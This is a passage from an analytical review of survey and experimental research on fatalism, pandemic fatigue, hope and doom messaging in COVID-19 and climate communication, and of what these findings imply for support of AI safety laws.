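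If Angrisani and colleagues are right, fear tends to raise confidence in the remedy, which is the opposite of what would support the claim. But this pattern isn't universal. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* found that people in Switzerland who feared the virus more were also more fatalistic, while fear and fatalism were unrelated in Israel.

### Messages that told people to give up

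Akesson's team asked only about private precautions, but Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, also asked about public measures. On 27 March 2020, they gave one group of Americans an essay that called the virus unstoppable and argued for letting it run its course. A second group read an essay saying that distancing had worked in China and South Korea and would buy time for a vaccine. Both essays opened with the same paragraph about an invisible killer. A third group read nothing. The 851 people in the final sample then rated their agreement with 16 statements about fatalism and 11 about supporting the fight against the virus. Most of the 11 concerned their own distancing, but some covered public policy, including support for lockdowns.

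The gloomy essay made people a little more fatalistic (*d* = 0.17) but did not change their support for the measures (*d* = 0.00). The hopeful essay made people a little less fatalistic (*d* = −0.22) and raised their support (*d* = 0.21).

Hayes and Clerk think the gloomy essay had two effects that cancelled out, with some readers giving up and others becoming more determined because they resented the pressure. They looked for traits that would predict how a reader responded and found none. A simpler explanation may be that the shared opening frightened readers into more support and the rest of the essay then reduced it. The estimate of how much the essay lowered support by making people fatalistic is also uncertain, since its margin of error just includes zero.

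Across all participants, fatalism and support had a correlation of −0.78. Much of this probably comes from the wording of the survey, which would make it weaker evidence that fatalists oppose public measures than its size suggests. One of the fatalism statements was that social distancing is "NOT a good way to fight covid-19", and people who agree with that are unlikely to say they will keep their distance.

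A much larger experiment tested tone rather than hopelessness. Dorison, Coles and colleagues (2022), in *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, compared messages about what people stood to lose by ignoring health advice with messages about what they would gain by following it. The loss messages made people more anxious but had almost no other effect, and this held across 84 countries, three wordings and 560 ways of processing the data. *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* (Buchanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) lists attitudes to prevention policies among the outcomes, so the finding covers support for public measures as well as private intentions.

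Smaller studies conflict on whether gain or loss framing works better. The results in *Framing Messages to Deal With the COVID-19 Crisis* (Gantiva, Jiménez-Leal and Urriago-Rayo, 2021) favour gains, but its 319 participants chose the message they *thought* would work best, and such guesses are often wrong. The review *Prospect Theory* describes an online and field experiment by Neumer and colleagues in which loss-framed messages did more to increase physical distancing. None of this shows a backfire. But every message in the 84-country experiment came with advice on what to do, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to dread when they get no such advice.

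### Pandemic fatigue

People also stopped cooperating because they were worn out. Pandemic fatigue is exhaustion with the restrictions, advice and news. It differs from hopelessness because a tired person may still believe that lockdowns work. Another survey by Jørgensen's group covered eight Western countries in 2020 and 2021. Wang (2024) reports in *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* that the survey found fatigue grew with time, with stricter rules and when the pandemic became less severe. Tired people were more likely to oppose restrictions, worry about democratic rights and support protests.

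The damage extended beyond health policy. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed the same people over time in four democracies. As a person's pandemic burden grew, they became less satisfied with the political system, more drawn to populist ideas and more inclined to share misinformation, but their solidarity with other people did not decline.

Wang's own study, in China, is especially useful because it measured fatigue, fatalism and support for a government policy together. Wang surveyed 460 people in June 2022, soon after Shanghai's two-month lockdown, and another 450 on 2 December, days after protests in several cities. People with more pandemic fatigue were much less supportive of the "zero-COVID" policy of lockdowns and mass testing (a coefficient of −0.40, roughly comparable to a correlation). More fatalistic people were slightly more supportive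 of the policy (0.10) and slightly less supportive of relaxing the rules (−0.12).

Wang had predicted the opposite. He suggests that people who feel defenceless on their own may turn to the state. That is plausible, but two of the three statements he used to measure fatalism blamed other countries' lax policies, and people who resent lax policies abroad will tend to like strict ones at home. Censorship and public trust in government in China may also have affected the result. Even so, the study is a counterexample to the assumption that anyone who feels helpless about a danger will stop wanting the government to fight it.

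### From precautions to laws

The model applies to some laws but not others. Suppose 20 companies around the world could each build a dangerous AI system, and a national law would stop ten of them. If each company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the law cuts the overall risk by 8.6 percentage points, just as in the contacts example. If each has a 30% chance, the law cuts it by only 2.7 points, so someone who believes the higher figure has good reason to see little value in the law. A treaty that stopped all 20 would cut the risk by 18 points in the first case and almost 100 in the second. Believing the risk is higher can therefore weaken the case for partial measures and strengthen the case for complete ones, provided people think a complete one is achievable.

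A law also binds people who would never take precautions voluntarily, so someone who has given up on her own precautions could be *more* eager for a lockdown. Akesson's estimate of half a point per extra person is therefore weak evidence about support for AI rules in polls. It is more relevant to acts that take effort, such as joining a campaign, where people do ask whether taking part is worth it.

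The findings on fatigue probably apply least to AI policy. Lockdowns closed schools and kept families apart, whereas safety tests for AI companies would require almost nothing of most voters. Voters could still tire of the subject itself if a campaign repeated the same alarm for years. Wang's measure of fatigue covered this too, with the statement "I'm sick of hearing about COVID-19".

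## Climate surveys on hopelessness and policy support

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than a virus does. It threatens everyone, the main remedies are laws and treaties, and no one person's efforts make much difference. American researchers have polled the public about climate change since 2008, often asking about emotions, doubts and support for laws in the same questionnaire. People who think nothing can be done about the climate support fewer laws than others, but people who merely expect humanity to fail tend to support more.

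### Doubting that people will act and doubting that they can

In April 2013, Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues asked 674 Americans who believed in global warming what made them hopeful that it could be reduced, and what made them doubtful (*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization*, 2019). About 65% answered the hope question and 70% the doubt question. The most common answer about hope was that they had none (17%), followed by seeing other people make an effort (16%).

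Most doubts were about other people. A quarter of those who answered said that the public doesn't care enough or has other priorities, 18% blamed greed or money, and 10% blamed politics. Only 6% said it was too late. Another 10% thought the matter was in the hands of God or nature, for example, "Man can't control Mother Nature".

The researchers then turned these answers into statements and put them to a second national sample in December 2013. They excluded people who were very or extremely sure that global warming wasn't happening and people who had skipped too many questions, which left 1,310 respondents. Most of the statements fell into four groups. The researchers compared each group of statements with support for six policies, such as regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant, and with willingness to take 14 political actions, such as signing a petition or writing to an official, if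 someone the respondent liked and respected asked.

| Belief | Example | Policy support | Willingness to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to take individual action | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| False hope | There is no need to worry, because nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Fatalistic doubt | Humans can't affect the climate, or it is already too late | −0.25 | −0.29 |

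The numbers are standardised regression coefficients. Each is the difference in an outcome, in standard deviations, between people who differ by one standard deviation in one belief but are alike in the other three. The −0.25 for fatalistic doubt is a difference of about a sixth of a point on the four-point scale of policy support. Together the four beliefs accounted for 28% of the variation in support and 26% of the variation in willingness to act.

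People who doubted that others *will* act supported more climate policy than average, while those who believed that people *can't* act supported less. Both groups think the future looks bad, so a poll that asked only whether global warming would be solved would have combined them, and their opposite differences in policy support would have partly cancelled out.

People who were hopeful about humanity were more willing to act politically, and this link was stronger among those with more constructive doubt, who thought that other people weren't doing enough (an interaction of 0.12). By a rough calculation from the coefficients, the slope for hope was about 0.27 among people one standard deviation above average in constructive doubt and about 0.03 among people one standard deviation below. Olson's account of collective action would predict this, because people who are confident that others will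 solve a problem have little reason to spend their own time on it. For policy support, the interaction was too small to distinguish from zero.

Activists seem to fit this description. Bloodhart, a psychologist, told Undark for *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* that the serious campaigners she knows have "a little bit of hope, but they mostly are pretty pessimistic", though she stressed that this was her own impression. Marlon's group also cite dozens of interviews that other researchers held at a climate march. Some marchers had no hope and marched out of a sense of duty, while others became hopeful only when they arrived and saw the crowd.

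If hopelessness reduces action before it reduces stated support, fatalistic doubt should be more closely tied to willingness to act than to policy support. It was, but only slightly (−0.29 versus −0.25). This was a weak test because saying that one would probably sign a petition if a friend asked takes almost as little effort as agreeing with a policy. Willingness to act and policy support had a correlation of 0.69.

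The survey is weaker evidence about response efficacy than it seems. Marlon's group measured response efficacy only by asking whether people agreed that one individual's actions won't make any difference to global warming, and found that this added almost nothing beyond the four beliefs. But a person can agree with that statement and still be certain that a carbon law would work. The researchers did not ask whether each policy would reduce warming, which is the *e* in the *p* × *e* calculation.

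### How many people have given up

*Climate Change in the American Mind*, a survey that George Mason University and Yale run about twice a year, asked 1,040 American adults in May 2025 whether they agreed that "it's already too late to do anything about global warming." Only 16% agreed, including 3% who agreed strongly, while 60% disagreed and 18% didn't know.

The share has not risen steadily despite years of alarming news. It was 17% in April 2022 (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, *Climate Change in the American Mind, April 2022*) and 13% in the October 2023 wave (published by George Mason University). John Kotcher, one of the survey's investigators, told Undark that this calls into question whether fatalism is growing at all.

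Many more people feel hopeless about global warming than believe it is too late to act. Yale and George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) reports that 40% of respondents felt at least moderately hopeless in November 2025, six points more than in the spring. That puts the May 2025 figure at about 34%, while 16% of the same sample thought it was too late. At least half of those who felt hopeless therefore did not say that nothing could be done. Asking about the feeling rather than the belief more than doubled the share of people counted as hopeless.

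Expecting the worst is also much more common than giving up. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful* surveyed 1,126 adults in December 2025. A quarter thought climate change was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Asked which view came closest to their own, only 9% chose "too late" to avoid the worst effects, while 40% chose the view that the world can still avoid them with drastic change. Even if the 9% all belonged to the quarter who thought extinction likely, nearly two-thirds of that quarter had not given up.

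Pessimism has grown among Democrats in particular. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) found that 69% of Democrats in March 2026 expected the world's countries not to do enough, up from 51% in 2022. Yet the share of Democrats who said the federal government was doing too little about climate change rose from 80% in 2023 to 87%, when it should have fallen if such pessimism made people stop asking for laws.

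The most likely reason for both changes is that Donald Trump returned to office and cut back climate policy. In his first term, 89% of Democrats said the government was doing too little. Pessimism rose by 18 points in one group without any fall in that group's demands for government action, though the figures can't show that pessimism makes people demand more.

### Who would pay

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, but Mayer and Smith (2019), in *The influence of fatalistic beliefs about climate change on behavioural change*, used two surveys of more than 50,000 people in 48 countries. They defined climate fatalism as believing that climate change is unstoppable and feeling unable to make a difference. They compared it with whether people had changed their behaviour and whether they would pay to address the problem.

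Mayer and Smith found that people who saw climate change as dangerous were more likely to change their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it, while people who thought it unstoppable were less likely to do either. The effect of perceived risk also depended on how fatalistic people were, as one would expect if danger motivates people more when they believe something can be done about it. Mayer and Smith advise communicators to present climate change as difficult but solvable.

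Willingness to pay is a harder test than policy support because respondents have to imagine losing money. It is also less relevant to AI, since a voter who wouldn't pay a green tax because they think climate change can't be stopped might still support making AI companies pay for safety tests.

The relationship between emotions and policy support also depends on the kind of policy. In *Emotional signatures of climate policy support*, Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2024) combined 15 waves of the American survey from 2010 to 2022, with 16,605 respondents. They sorted climate policies into those that cost households money, those that regulate polluters, those that invest in new technology or infrastructure, and those that help the communities most harmed. They compared support for each kind with how strongly people felt guilt, anger, hope, fear and sadness, controlling for political ideology,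 age, race, education and gender.

Guilt was most closely tied to support for the costly policies, and hope to support for the investments. Fear was most closely tied to support for regulation, and it was also the strongest predictor of support for every kind of policy. Most AI safety laws are regulation, so this is the climate result that campaigners who warn about AI would most like to hold for AI. Two of the researchers' predictions failed. They expected anger to be most closely tied to support for regulating polluters, but it was most closely tied to support for policies that cost households money. They expected sadness to be most closely tied to support for helping the most harmed communities, but it was most closely tied to support for the investments.

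### What it means to feel hopeless

Myers and colleagues measured hopelessness only as one of three feelings in their sadness scale, alongside "sad" and "depressed". Answers to the three items were closely correlated (0.69 on average), so a respondent who says she feels hopeless about the climate may mostly mean that it makes her sad, and people rarely feel sad about a problem they don't believe is real.

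Survey questions about feelings towards an issue also partly measure whether people take the issue seriously. Someone who thinks global warming is a hoax will answer "not at all" for fear, sadness and hopelessness alike, and will also oppose climate laws. Almost any emotion could therefore appear to go with support. This would explain why *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition* (Smith and Leiserowitz, 2013) found that worry, interest and hope were all strongly associated with support, even though worry and hope seem like opposites.

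Gradidge and colleagues (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they were feeling each of ten emotions at that moment, without mentioning the climate. People who felt more fearful supported more climate policies (a coefficient of 0.20), and people who felt more dread supported fewer (−0.24). Helplessness, the emotion closest to hopelessness, did not predict belief in climate change, policy support, or action.

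To measure action, the researchers gave participants a tedious task, ticking certain numbers on up to eight pages of sixty numbers each, and told them that a tree would be planted for each page they completed. Together, the ten emotions didn't predict how many pages people completed.

Gradidge's group suggest that dread is an intense form of fear. If so, the results match Witte's prediction that fear motivates people up to a point and then makes them defensive. But the evidence is weak. The team tested ten emotions against three outcomes without predicting any result in advance. Three of the 30 coefficients were significant at the usual threshold, and chance alone would produce one or two. Neither the fear result nor the dread result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing ten emotions.

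Fear and dread are also near-synonyms. When two predictors overlap, a regression estimates each one's effect with the other held constant, and small quirks in the data can then give them opposite signs. All ten emotions together accounted for about 5% of the variation in policy support. The helplessness result is also weak evidence that hopelessness does no harm, since people may feel generally helpless for reasons unrelated to climate change, such as divorce or debt.

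Distress about the climate itself seems to go with more action. Undark describes a survey of more than 2,000 American adults in which those with climate-related distress were more likely to take part in collective action or say they were willing to. The article also describes "defensive pessimists", who imagine the worst outcome to drive themselves to prevent it. In one experiment, such people did poorly on a word puzzle after imagining things would go well and much better after imagining they would go badly. No one has tested whether they behave the same way when facing a danger they can't avert alone.

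### Why a correlation can't settle the question

Every survey in this group measured people's beliefs and policy support at the same time, so there are at least three possible explanations for why fatalists support fewer climate laws, only one of which would worry campaigners.

Hopelessness may lower support for climate policy, but opposition to the policy may also come first. Someone who already dislikes carbon taxes may say it's too late to act because that seems a respectable reason to reject them. Marlon and colleagues suspect something similar about false hope, which they think people use "to rationalize inaction". They also mention solution aversion, a tendency of some conservatives to deny a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. In their first survey, conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that it was too late or that the matter was in the hands of God or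 nature.

Belief that federal action would work is just as partisan. Among Americans who thought climate change was doing at least some harm, Kennedy and Pula found that 80% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans said the federal government could do a lot to reduce its effects. Some of the Republicans who disagreed may have examined the policies and judged them useless, but many probably distrust federal action on any subject. Marlon's group found similar results after controlling for political ideology, age, education and gender, which counts against a purely partisan explanation. But a liberal-to-conservative scale is a crude measure of how someone feels about carbon rules, so controlling for ideology may not fully account for those feelings.

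Finally, the questions may not measure despair at all. One of Marlon's four fatalism statements was that humans can't affect global warming "because you can't fight Mother Nature". People who agree with it may think the warming is natural. In April 2026, Yale and George Mason University found that 27% of Americans thought so. These people have a good reason to oppose carbon rules even if they aren't hopeless or worried.

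Marlon's data suggest that many of the fatalists were of this sort. Fatalistic doubt correlated at 0.64 with false hope, which was measured with statements including "We don't need to worry" about global warming because nature will take care of it. Someone in despair would be unlikely to agree with that.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the result. Suppose 150 of 1,000 respondents agree with the fatalism statements, 100 because they think warming is natural and 50 because they despair. Support for carbon rules is 20% among the 100, and 80% among both the 50 and the other 850 respondents. The survey would then show 40% support among "fatalists" and 80% among everyone else, even though despair had no effect on support.

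YouGov's question handles this better because it included a separate answer for people who thought the world would avoid the worst effects without taking any steps. Nine percent chose it, the same share as chose "too late". Mayer and Smith's measure is probably somewhere in between, since people can call climate change unstoppable either because they think it is natural or because they think governments have left it too late.

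The link between constructive doubt and policy support needs the same caution. People who care about the climate notice that others do little, so concern may produce both the doubt and the support for laws. In that case, telling the public that nobody is doing enough would not win new supporters. Action can also change beliefs. In a survey taken after the march, the marchers who found hope in the crowd would have looked like people who had marched because they were hopeful.

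Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether their hope or their support changed first, though an outside event, such as an election, could still have changed both. To test whether hopelessness itself lowers support, researchers have to change how hopeless people are. Some have tried to do this by randomly assigning climate messages.

Survey questions about AI could mix up different people in much the same way, though the misleading group would be different. A frightened person might say "Nobody can stop AI," but so might an investor who is delighted about it. If the investor also opposes regulation, a pollster who counts both as fatalists will find that fatalism goes with opposition to safety laws, even if the frightened person supports them.

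## Climate experiments with doom messages

In the largest randomized experiment on climate messages, a doom text made people more willing to post about the climate, left their support for climate policy unchanged and reduced the effort they put into planting trees. The drop in action without a drop in support matches the hopelessness claim. But some of the cheerful messages also reduced tree planting, and the doom text described the consequences of climate change without addressing whether anyone could prevent them.

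### One doom text in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) ran a megastudy, a single experiment that compares many messages on the same outcomes. They asked researchers around the world for messages that might get people to act on climate change and chose 11 of the 36 proposed, each meant to take about five minutes at most. They analyzed data from 59,440 people in 63 countries who took part between July 2022 and July 2023. Each person saw one of the 11 messages or, in the control group, a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

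Three messages described what other people think or do. One said that concern is growing, another that most people are already cutting their emissions, and the third that most people in the participant's country see climate change as a global emergency. Two messages appealed to national loyalty. Two asked participants to write a letter, one to a child who would read it in 2055 and the other to themselves, as if writing from 2030. The others were a pie chart showing that 99% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, examples of successful campaigns, a description of recent disasters in the participant's region, and the doom text.

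In *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024) called the doom text "negative emotion" and reported that its facts came from real news and media sources. Participants read that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had expected, and that anyone who worried mostly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible", even within a young adult's lifetime.

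Participants then rated their belief in four statements, such as that climate change is a global emergency, and their support for nine policies, from higher carbon taxes to more public transport. Those who used social media said whether they would share a post about the climate. Finally, participants did the number-ticking task for planting trees that Gradidge's group also used.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Its effect | Effect of the doom text |
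| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in climate change | Recent disasters in the participant's region | +2.3% | None |
| Policy support | Letter to a child | +2.6% | None |
| Willingness to share a post | The doom text | +12.1% | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None did better than the Dickens passage | | Fewer trees |

Even the most effective message barely raised policy support. There may have been little room for it to rise, since average support was already 72 out of 100 and the nine policies included popular measures such as laws to keep the oceans clean.

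The letter may also have worked because participants wrote it themselves. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or a letter that an AI system had written in the voice of someone from the future, in some cases the parent's own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their policy support or their donations to an environmental charity. However, the comparison group also read about the climate, which made an effect of the letters harder to detect.

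The sharing result counts against the idea that the doom text made people give up. The post that participants could share was about cutting food emissions by 60% by leaving out meat and dairy at two out of three meals, which it described as an easy way to fight climate change. People who had just concluded that nothing could be done would have little reason to share it. Still, agreeing to share a post takes only a second, and a frightened person may agree to share anything about the climate.

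The doom text seemed to reduce policy support among people who doubted climate change, those with a belief score below about 65 out of 100. The average score was 86, so this group was small. Vlasceanu's team also had no measure of belief from before the message, so they estimated it by subtracting the message's estimated effect from the answers people gave afterwards.

If the backfire is real, it looks more like denial than despair. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes an earlier experiment at the University of California, Berkeley. Robb Willer, one of the researchers, explained that dire warnings threaten people's sense that the world is safe, stable and fair, and that people committed to that view respond by discounting the evidence. Campaigners lose support through both denial and despair, but reassurance that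 the problem is solvable may not win back people who doubt it exists.

### Why readers of the doom text planted fewer trees

In a summary for the website Resilience, the megastudy's researchers called doom and gloom "the absolute worst for motivating action" and concluded that critics were right to fear it could demoralise the public. Their paper more cautiously lists learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they think their efforts make no difference, as one of several possible explanations.

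Participants may instead have run out of time or patience. The messages that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and participants expected the whole survey to last 15 minutes. Vlasceanu and colleagues list these messages as the doom text, the disasters message, the letter to a child and the appeal to work together with one's compatriots. The letter and the appeal are hopeful in tone, and the letter increased policy support more than any other message, so tiredness explains their effect on tree planting more easily than hopelessness does.

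The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by adjusting for how long each person spent on the message. Some of the reductions remained, which is consistent with a demoralising effect. But the adjustment is unreliable, because people who spend longer on a climate message may do so because they care about the climate, and they would plant more trees anyway.

The tree task is also a questionable measure of political engagement. Berkebile-Weinberg's group split the control group from 60 countries into a more liberal and a more conservative half. The liberals supported climate policy more (70.5 against 67.1 out of 100), but the conservatives planted about as many trees (5.1 against 5.0). Completing the task's eight pages of number-ticking may depend more on diligence than on politics. Still, participants who supported climate policy more strongly planted more trees in every group of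 the megastudy, so the task has some connection to people's views.

On this evidence, the doom text probably reduced effort, but hopelessness is only one possible cause. A better test would offer people a quick political action right after the message, so that tiredness mattered less.

### Fear with a way out

Goldwert and Vlasceanu, in *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*, came closer to this by asking Americans to write to their representatives. More than 31,000 people began the survey, and each received one of 17 messages or, in the control group, a video about tying knots.

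None of the 17 messages consisted only of doom. The closest came from Willer and two colleagues, who designed it to avoid the backfire he had seen at Berkeley. Participants saw the extreme effects of climate change on children, the elderly and the poor, rated how fair those effects were, and then read that collective action and innovation could prevent them. Another message listed what climate change costs households and then described actions that help. A third was almost entirely about whether action works, with evidence that sharing videos, writing to politicians, donating and marching make a difference.

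| Message | Political advocacy (*d*) | Wrote a letter supporting climate action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat, injustice and solutions | 0.05 | 37% |
| Household costs and useful actions | 0.09 | 36% |
| Evidence that collective action works | 0.14 | 38% |
| Letter to a child | 0.14 | 30% |
| Control group (knots) | | 34% |

The percentages are rough conversions from the researchers' statistical model. Political advocacy is an index that includes the letter, and the effects on it are adjusted for how long each message took. The threat message had no clear effect on the index, but it slightly increased letter writing, by more than chance alone would usually produce. Messages that told people others were angry about climate inaction, or that mixed stories of injustice with stories of successful protest, increased letter writing by about as much. People who had already written a letter to a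 child were the least likely to write another, which again suggests that people's effort runs out.

The differences between groups are less reliable because many people quit the survey. Only 61% of the control group finished it, compared with 73% of those who saw the threat message. If the people who quit the control group were less interested than those who stayed, the comparison would understate the message's effect, but other patterns of quitting could make it overstate the effect.

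In the United States, a frightening message that included solutions did not backfire and may have helped a little. This fits the health research, in which fear appeals worked better when they included a convincing remedy. The experiment had no version without the solutions, so it can't show what the same frightening pictures would have done alone.

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found a stronger effect from imagining a bad future. They assigned 7,624 American adults to one of 17 short exercises or a control group, then asked whether they intended to do more of 12 actions, seven of them private (such as eating vegan meals) and five collective (such as donating or volunteering). The exercise that raised intentions most asked participants to imagine living in a bad future caused by failure to address climate change,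 one that people could have prevented. It increased their fear, anger and perception of risk.

The frightening exercise raised *p* in the *p* × *e* calculation and increased participants' intentions to act, but it did not raise *e*, their belief in how much the 12 actions would achieve. Participants who learned how much each action would cut emissions thought the actions more effective but were no more willing to take them. Sinclair's group conclude that changing beliefs about efficacy may be neither necessary nor sufficient to motivate people.

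*e* may still matter. The imagined future was preventable by design, so the exercise gave participants no reason to think that action was useless. The information described what would happen if many people took an action, which does little to reassure someone who doubts that many people will.

### What hopeful messages achieve

If hopelessness makes people give up, hope should make them do more. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim, 2023) pooled 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, which included private habits, political action, policy support and seeking information. People who felt more hopeful were slightly more engaged (a correlation of 0.18), but the link depended heavily on what they were hopeful about.

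| What people were hopeful about | Correlation with engagement |
| --- | --- |
| Taking action, alone or with others | 0.40 |
| Goals and solutions for society | 0.25 |
| Climate change in general | 0.13 |
| Climate change being no real problem | −0.40 |

People who plan to act and people who see nothing to worry about can both give a hopeful answer to a general question such as "How hopeful are you about climate change?", so the two groups cancel out in the results. Marlon's survey showed that questions about hopelessness have the same problem.

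All these correlations come from single surveys. The effect was much smaller in the experiments, where researchers tried to create hope. On average, 33 hopeful messages and exercises raised engagement by a *d* of 0.08, and the true figure could be close to zero. The most common kind told people that society could solve the problem, and its effect (0.05) was indistinguishable from zero. Lengthy exercises, such as a training programme, did far better (0.49), but there were only two of them.

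The results were weak partly because the messages didn't make people much more hopeful, raising hope by an average *d* of 0.31. Geiger and colleagues multiplied this by the correlation of 0.18 and got an expected effect of about 0.06, close to what the experiments found. By the same arithmetic, a doom text that lowered hope by 0.31 would lower engagement by only about 0.06, too little for most experiments to detect. This assumes that losing hope reduces engagement as much as gaining hope increases it, which nobody has established. A small drop in hope may not change people's behavior, but losing all hope may make them stop engaging altogether.

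There is also reason to doubt that hope was what increased engagement. When Geiger's group removed a single unusual study, the messages that raised hope most increased engagement no more than the others did.

Hopeful messages can even do harm if people take them as a sign that the problem is under control. In 2014 carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, and Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, tested whether this news would motivate people. In their main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions. Those who read the optimistic message felt less at risk and less distressed than those who read the pessimistic one, and were therefore less motivated to help reduce emissions. The optimistic message also didn't make them feel more effective.

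The main comparison is between good and bad news, so the result supports pessimistic messages as much as it counts against hopeful ones. People who read that progress was poor did not give up. But slow progress is far from hopeless, and readers could easily take it as a reason to push harder.

Hornsey and Fielding's optimistic message was also about the danger getting smaller. A message that a proposed law would work gives people a different kind of hope, since it raises *e* without changing *p*. Campaigners who worry about hopelessness usually want to spread this kind of message, and the experiment is not evidence against it.

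### Imagining a good or a bad future

Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, measured both hope and fear. They asked Americans who accepted that humans cause climate change to picture a future in which society either had or had not dealt with the problem. Participants chose three images that matched their vision, such as solar panels or a dying coral reef, and wrote about it for at least three minutes. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they intended to take eight kinds of action, including voting, signing petitions, joining protests and saving energy.

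In the first study, with 413 people, imagining the good future raised intentions, while imagining the bad one made no clear difference. The second study, with 440 people, added a group that thought about the state of the climate today, and the groups ranked in a different order.

| What participants did | Intentions, first study | Intentions, second study | Hope, second study | Fear, second study |
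| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined a good future | 4.01 | 3.62 | 3.74 | 3.39 |
| Imagined a bad future | 3.80 | 3.96 | 2.79 | 4.40 |
| Thought about the present | | 3.93 | 2.85 | 4.22 |
| Had no task | 3.63 | 3.35 | 3.18 | 3.43 |

The second study is the clearest example in this literature of a doom message having two opposing effects. People who imagined a bad future were less hopeful than people who had no task, which the researchers estimate lowered their intentions by 0.09. They were also more afraid, which raised their intentions by 0.23, more than offsetting the effect of lost hope. Imagining a good future raised intentions by 0.11 through greater hope and lowered them by 0.12 through reduced fear, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

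These estimates are less secure than the group averages, because Daysh's team randomly assigned what people imagined but not the emotions they felt. People who already cared about the climate may have felt more fear during the task and been readier to act for the same reason. The group that thought about the present also had intentions almost as high as those of the people who imagined a bad future, so a few minutes of thinking about the climate may have been enough to raise intentions, without any dystopia.

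The two studies also differ on which future motivates people more. In Sinclair's larger experiment, both exercises about a bad future raised intentions to act and the exercises about a good one did not, which supports the second study. In all three experiments, people who had pictured a ruined planet were at least as willing to act as people who were given no exercise.

### Telling people what scientists project

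Plain descriptions of the future seem to have little effect of any kind. *The Limits of Alarm* (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026) reports two Spanish surveys in which people saw descriptions of alternative climate futures. The descriptions had no significant effect on whether people supported publicly funded climate measures or would pay towards them.

Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) registered a plan for a much larger trial, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, which would survey 10,000 adults in the United States through the polling company YouGov. One group would learn what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projects about the impacts of warming. Another would also learn about projections of economic and population growth. Each would have its own control group.

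The economists planned to measure support for mild policies, such as labelling and moderate carbon taxes, separately from support for drastic ones, such as large carbon taxes and bans on fossil fuels. They also planned to ask whether participants approved of protest, up to civil disobedience, and to let them choose between keeping a cash bonus and spending it on cutting emissions. They predicted that the projections of impacts would increase support for mild measures and leave support for drastic ones unchanged. They expected that adding the projections of growth would reduce support for drastic measures.

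The last prediction reverses the usual worry that hopelessness reduces support for policy. If it holds, people who think the future is bleaker than scientists do are more willing to accept drastic policies, and correcting their gloom would reduce support for those policies. Someone who rejects annual safety reports for AI companies but would vote for a worldwide halt holds a similar position. The trial is sensitive enough to be informative, since it could detect a *d* of about 0.07 to 0.09 for each kind of information, and the best message in the 63-country megastudy raised policy support by a *d* of roughly 0.13.

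The team collected the answers in November and December 2025, according to the workshop slides *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues, 2026). The registry entry gives the predictions but no results. Even once available, the results will provide little evidence about hopelessness caused by a doom text, because the participants read scientific projections instead, which may well reassure the people who are most afraid.

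### The missing test of hopelessness

None of these climate experiments told people that action was useless. Most of the frightening messages described the danger without mentioning a remedy, or described it and then offered a solution. Vlasceanu's team asked people how helpless they felt before and after reading the doom text, but not whether they thought a carbon tax would work. Readers could have come away thinking either that other people won't act or that they can't, two doubts that Marlon's survey distinguished.

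The questionnaire may also have undone some of the gloom. After reading the doom message, participants saw a list of nine things governments could do about climate change, and before the tree task they were told that planting trees is one of the best ways to fight it. Grim articles outside an experiment often end without either kind of information.

To isolate the effect of hopelessness, researchers would need to hold the danger constant and vary only whether the text presents it as preventable. Hayes and Clerk came closest to this with an essay that called the coronavirus unstoppable, but it made readers only slightly more fatalistic.

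### What one reading of one text can show

The participants in these experiments had heard about climate change for years, so the experiments test whether one more grim article changes people's minds. The first warning someone hears, or the thousandth in a decade, could have quite different effects. The control group had also lived through those years of coverage, so comparing the groups can't measure any fatigue or resolve the coverage had already produced.

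Each megastudy also used only one version of each message, so the researchers could not separate the effect of doom in general from any effects of the doom text's length, pictures or slightly scolding tone. Testing several doom texts by different writers would help more than having another 50,000 people read the same one.

The doom text might have left policy support unchanged because nobody reacted, or because it motivated some readers and discouraged as many others, as Hayes and Clerk suspected their essay did. To tell which, researchers need to ask people, before they read the message, whether they think the remedy would work, and then check whether the doubters respond differently.

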